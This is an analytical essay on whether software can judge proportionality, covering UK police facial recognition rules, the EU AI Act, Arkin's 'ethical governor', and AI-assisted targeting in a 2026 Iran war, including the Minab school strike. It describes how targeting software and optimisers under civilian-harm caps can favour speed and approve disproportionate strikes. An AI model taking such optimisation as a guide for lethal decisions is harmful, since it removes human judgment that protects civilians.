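On 4 November 2026 the UK government announced plans for a law on police use of facial recognition in England and Wales. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a statutory code of practice and independent testing for bias by age, gender or race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. The law would require use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so police would use the technology only in areas where they believe wanted people could be.

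"Could be present" is a weak suitability test because, with thousands of people on a watchlist, officers could believe it is met on almost any busy street. The Met already applies a stricter condition to deployments based on specific intelligence, for which a particular person must be "likely" to be there. The announcement gives no figure for the minimum effect, the slack or the acceptable ratio of harm to benefit.

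William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had asked for a regime that puts necessity and proportionality into practice. He welcomed the plans but said they lacked detail. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what the measures of necessity and proportionality will look like, who will judge each technology, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which may contain some of the answers.

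The EU's AI Act settles more of the balance beforehand. It bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first but must apply for approval within 24 hours.

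Software could check the type of crime, the sentence and the approval. It could therefore block a search for shoplifters, which the Met's policy may permit if theft is a problem in the hotspot. But the Act also requires the police to weigh the harm of not using the system against the consequences for people's rights, which remains a judgment. Ferrigno and colleagues add that the Act requires those who deploy high-risk systems to keep logs, and requires police forces to document each use and report every year.

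Campaigners and researchers want Britain to adopt similar limits. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, a response to the government's consultation, recommends setting out a short list of purposes in legislation and requiring independent authorisation for the most intrusive uses. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026) proposes low, medium and high tiers of risk. Before a high-risk use, police would need approval from an independent regulator, and the technology would have to be certified. A machine could check for the approval and the certification, but people would have to decide which tier a use belongs in.

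### How much should designers encode?

The advantage of hard limits is that they still apply when an officer is in a hurry or convinced that a case is special. They also treat every deployment alike. For example, the South Wales Police procedure in the *Bridges* case said that false alerts should not exceed one in 1,000. Setting A would be right at that limit and setting B at a tenth of it, so the limit would allow both settings but rule out anything much worse than setting A.

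Logs let people check whether the estimates were right. Because the Met kept records, the High Court could learn that 2.1% of the force's alerts between January and early September 2024 were false. After the new policy took effect, none of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year was false. The threshold had also risen by then, so the improvement can't be credited to the policy alone.

The main objection is that numbers can make a weak judgment look exact. The ratio of 11 false stops to one identification depends on small counts. It would be 15 if setting A found 17 people instead of 18, and 9 if it found 19. The police also could not verify those counts on the street, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. They would have to estimate the counts from tests with known faces.

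Benefits are even harder to attribute. The Home Office reports that overall crime in the area of the Croydon pilot fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. Without a similar area for comparison, this figure cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused. The police might also have caught some of the 173 people without them. An optimiser that attributed the whole fall and all 173 people caught to the cameras would accept more false stops than the evidence justifies.

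The 2026 case also shows how much a figure can depend on definitions. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated for the claimants that the Met's hotspot rules allowed cameras in 85% of its area. He later estimated 62% of London in an analysis limited to roads. The Met calculated that only 7.6% of London was both inside a hotspot and physically suitable. Holgate and Farbey found Utley's figures unhelpful because the size of the area a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful.

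The IPCO panel uses mathematics more modestly. Its guidelines include rough curves showing how the value of data might change as police collect more, such as one that flattens once further collection adds almost nothing. Applicants can use these curves to find the point where extra intrusion stops being worthwhile, but the panel says that "balancing is a judgment". A 2023 framework from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, offers similar structured guidance on automated analysis in national security.

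Automatic refusal is easier to defend than automatic approval. If a watchlist includes someone outside the permitted categories, or the false-alert rate exceeds its limit, software can block the deployment without having to judge whether it is proportionate. Passing those checks shows only that the deployment has broken no fixed rule. The decision to go ahead should stay with a person, who can consider alternatives such as a foot patrol and circumstances such as a nearby protest. The software can help by showing that person the trade-off. An officer who chose setting A would then have to write down why finding one more person was worth 11 false stops, and a court or watchdog could review that reason and disagree.

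## Can software weigh civilian harm against military advantage?

Armed forces already use software to find targets and to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. Whether those deaths would be acceptable is a legal judgment under the law of armed conflict, which has its own proportionality rule. The rule is looser than the three-part test courts apply to the police, and it contains no number or formula.

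### The treaty rule

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the rule is also part of customary international law.

"Expected" and "anticipated" refer to what the attacker could reasonably foresee when deciding. An attack may have been unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody, and lawful even if it killed many people, provided the attacker had no way of knowing they were there. "Concrete and direct" excludes vague or distant gains, such as a hope that the enemy will lose heart. "Excessive" means excessive relative to the military advantage, so no number of deaths is always allowed or always forbidden. Two deaths may be excessive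 if the target is a parked truck, and 20 may not be if it is a missile battery about to fire on a city.

The threshold for a crime is higher. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, the attacker must know that the harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall advantage.

Attackers have a separate duty to take precautions. They must do what they can to verify that the target is military, and choose the weapon and time that put civilians at the least risk. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), incidental harm to civilians can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. Suppose an army can bomb a depot at noon, with 12 expected civilian deaths, or at midnight, with two. Even if 12 deaths would not be excessive, the army must wait until midnight if waiting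 is feasible.

Both duties assume a lawful target. According to an ICRC casebook, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. No advantage justifies aiming at a school that has no military use.

The rule's wording also omits wounded soldiers. If a soldier is firing a machine gun beside several badly wounded comrades, an air strike would kill them all. The article mentions only civilians and civilian objects, and lawyers disagree about whether harm to the wounded must be weighed too. A designer who copied the treaty's wording into an objective would give the wounded a weight of zero.

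### What a collateral-damage estimate leaves out

Before a planned strike, military staff usually estimate the civilian harm. Broadly, they combine the effects of the weapon, the type of building and how many people are likely to be inside at that hour. If 40 people work in a building by day and each would have a one in four chance of dying, the estimate is ten deaths. If only four people are there at night, at the same risk, the estimate is one. These estimates let staff compare weapons and times of attack, which helps them take precautions.

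They cover only one side of the comparison, however. The commander still has to judge how much the strike would help, and that often depends on what else is destroyed. Suppose an enemy force can retreat over either of two bridges. Destroying one achieves almost nothing, because the force will use the other, but destroying both traps it. Software that scored each bridge separately and added the scores could not get both cases right.

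An estimate of civilian deaths also depends on the records used to make it. If a database lists a building as an empty depot, the estimate is zero. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the entry is out of date and the building is now a school, where 80 people would die. The expected number of deaths is then four, though the real number will be either zero or 80. Someone can check a recent photograph to find out whether the building is a school.

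### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. The name comes from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin's governor would sit between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon, and keep the weapon from firing unless the attack passed every check.

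The governor first applies rules taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks the attack if any rule prohibits it or no order calls for it. In one simulation, it stopped a drone from firing on fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. If the attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target without too much civilian harm. It allows more harm when the target's military necessity is higher.

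This works like a harm budget that grows with the importance of the task. A designer might allow no expected civilian deaths for a minor target, two for an important one and ten for a vital one. Searching for a less harmful weapon is an optimisation problem, and a computer may well do it better than a tired officer. But the judgment about what is excessive lies entirely in those limits and in the decision to call a target "vital", and people have to supply both before the governor can run.

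### Scale, context and responsibility

Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Privacy and safety don't either, but courts that weigh them can at least appeal to a constitution that both sides accept. Enemies in a war share little more than the treaty, and the attacker judges how much advantage it would gain.

Software can misread context even before the weighing starts. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented scenario in which a submarine's recognition software cannot tell whether a fishing boat is civilian. A heatmap shows the crew that the software has treated the boat's harpoon as a sign of a military vessel, and a person spots the mistake. A governor that received only the label "military" would have counted no civilians on board.

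The other long-standing objection is about blame. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can fairly be held responsible. To prevent this, Arkin's design requires a person to accept responsibility before the mission and for any override. Anneken and colleagues, who work for the defence company HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, go further and say that a human must remain the final and sole decision-maker. That requirement makes clear who must approve a decision, but the approval means little if the person had no time to check what the software proposed.

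### People make these mistakes too

Arkin mainly replies that the governor only has to do better than soldiers. A robot does not need to fire first to protect itself, and it feels no anger when a comrade dies. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines serving in Iraq reported mistreating civilians.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew, as O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

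The reply is stronger for mistakes caused by fear or haste than for those caused by false beliefs. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from assumptions nobody had challenged. AI that copies the existing process can make the same error faster.

### How speed and caps change the judgment

Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that this cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

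Faster planning could leave more time for checking, but only if the number of targets stays the same. In a hypothetical case, 50 teams review proposed targets for 24 hours, and one in 100 of those targets is a civilian building.

| | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per target | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Targets reviewed | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| Civilian buildings among them | 12 | 72 |
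| Share of those that reviewers catch | 90% | 50% |
| Civilian buildings struck | about 1 | 36 |

Quick review produces about six times as many strikes overall and 30 times as many on civilian buildings. An objective that counts strikes favours quick review because it has no term for strikes on civilian buildings.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, which leaves operators very little time to review each one. Feldstein also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted",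 but Iran was still fighting in November.

A cap on expected civilian deaths can still permit disproportionate strikes. Armed forces have often required a senior officer's approval above some number, and staff may come to treat everything below it as permitted. A cap of ten would allow a strike on a lone sentry that would kill nine civilians, although that would almost certainly be excessive for so small a gain. An optimiser that maximises advantage under the cap will also choose a plan with nine expected deaths over a harmless one that is even slightly less effective.

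In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that early in the Gaza war the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas fighter marked by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military replied that its procedures require an individual assessment of every target.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says that Iranian state media reported 168 deaths and that nobody has published a final count.

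The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

Press accounts, mostly from unnamed officials, give several causes of the strike. Sources quoted by Egypt Independent said the US military hit the school by accident, partly because old intelligence still described the site as a naval base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the analyst's note went unread and the military's systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)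 relays a CNN report that, according to three sources, officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency".

The role of AI is disputed. O'Connor notes that press reports also blame over-reliance on it, whereas Semafor's sources blame people. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Reports also conflict about Claude, the Anthropic language model used alongside Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

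These accounts can mostly be true together. Software can work as designed and still feed a bad record into a strike before anyone checks it. If the database listed the school as part of a naval base, a collateral-damage estimate would have been far too low, and Arkin's governor would probably have allowed the attack. Checking the age of the record would have been more useful than any formula for proportionality. CNN's sources say the targeting platform had such alerts, but officials could proceed without acting on them. Blocking the strike until somebody looked at a new photograph might have saved the school.

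### Official findings

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026. Early military reviews concluded that American forces were probably responsible, and a further inquiry reached US Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the delay since then reflected failures that went back years and involved many layers.

In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out both a stray missile and incidental damage from an attack on the base. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that, according to the mission, US forces acted on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, failed to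 verify it sufficiently and were reckless about the risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission therefore based its finding on inadequate verification, without weighing deaths against military advantage.

The mission had no answers from the United States and lacked the full results of the US internal inquiry. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), a post on an international law blog, also disputes the legal reasoning, although its author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) had already said in March that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions.

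### What governments and the ICRC want

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are designed to target people or whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. It accepts that software may inform decisions about attacks, but it wants people to make the legal judgments, including whether an attack is proportionate.

The US has committed to human judgment in its use of AI, but it is also under pressure to move quickly. The AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 require people to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment", as Anneken and colleagues summarise them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy. Since Minab, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Iran's ambassador told the UN Security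 Council in November that technology should be used only for peaceful purposes.

AI is more promising for checking intelligence than for weighing lives. A program could compare old and new images of every listed site and flag a new wall or a separate entrance, which Semafor says satellite images of the school showed. This wouldn't require putting a value on military advantage. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. He also wants armed forces to assess the effects of every operation that involves AI, because otherwise they can't tell whether the tools are making things better or worse.
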